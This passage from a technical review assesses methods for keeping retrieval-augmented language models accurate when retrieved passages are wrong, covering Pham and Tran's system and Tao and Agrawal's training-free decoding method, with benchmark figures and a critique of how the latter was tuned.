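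Finally, an operator has to know roughly how often the context is right. A guess may be enough, since the overall GRACE score barely changed for any π between 10% and 50%, but Pham and Tran leave estimating this rate from live traffic to future work. The gain also shrinks as the collection improves. With 90% of contexts right, Qwen's lead over the best other method was 3.5 points and no longer significant. The system makes about twelve model calls per question and takes 5.2 seconds with Qwen, compared with 0.07 seconds for ordinary RAG. If outright misinformation is as rare in ordinary search results as Cattan and colleagues' sample suggests, most users would see little benefit from the system.

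### Keeping the model's own words

Apart from Pham and Tran's system, the best candidate from 2026 is Tao and Agrawal's method, which needs no extra training and no estimate of π. Like CAD, it runs the model with and without the passage at each word. If the two sets of predictions are close and the model is confident without the passage, it outputs the word the model would have chosen without it. Otherwise, it uses the prediction with the passage, provided the model is at least slightly confident in it. For the remaining 1% to 2% of words, it uses a method related to CAD.

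The researchers tested it with passages containing a plausible wrong detail, such as a nearby year, and with helpful passages on questions the model had answered incorrectly without retrieval. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, judged by exact match.

| Model | Passages | No passages | Ordinary RAG | Tao and Agrawal's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plausible wrong detail | 60.4 | 36.2 | 66.0 |
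| | Helpful | 3.0 | 51.9 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Plausible wrong detail | 44.0 | 36.4 | 46.0 |
| | Helpful | 7.1 | 43.9 | 63.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Plausible wrong detail | 36.2 | 34.2 | 40.0 |
| | Helpful | 5.0 | 45.4 | 61.4 |

The method's reported scores beat the no-retrieval baseline for all three models, but the result for the smaller Llama is doubtful. In the paper's other tables, the method scores about 30% or 47% on the same kind of passage, below the 60.4% for the model alone, and the researchers chose the method's thresholds on this model's test questions. They reused those thresholds unchanged on the other two models, which makes those results more convincing, but the leads over the baseline are only 2 and 4 points.

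The method also seems to protect only against passages that mislead weakly. Tao and Agrawal tested it on questions whose passages had a swapped name, with scoring that counts the false name as the right answer. The smaller Llama gave the false name 54.6% of the time with the method and 50.6% with ordinary RAG, and the other two models also gave it more often with the method. The method switches to the passage when the passage changes the model's predictions a lot, and a strongly worded false passage does this.
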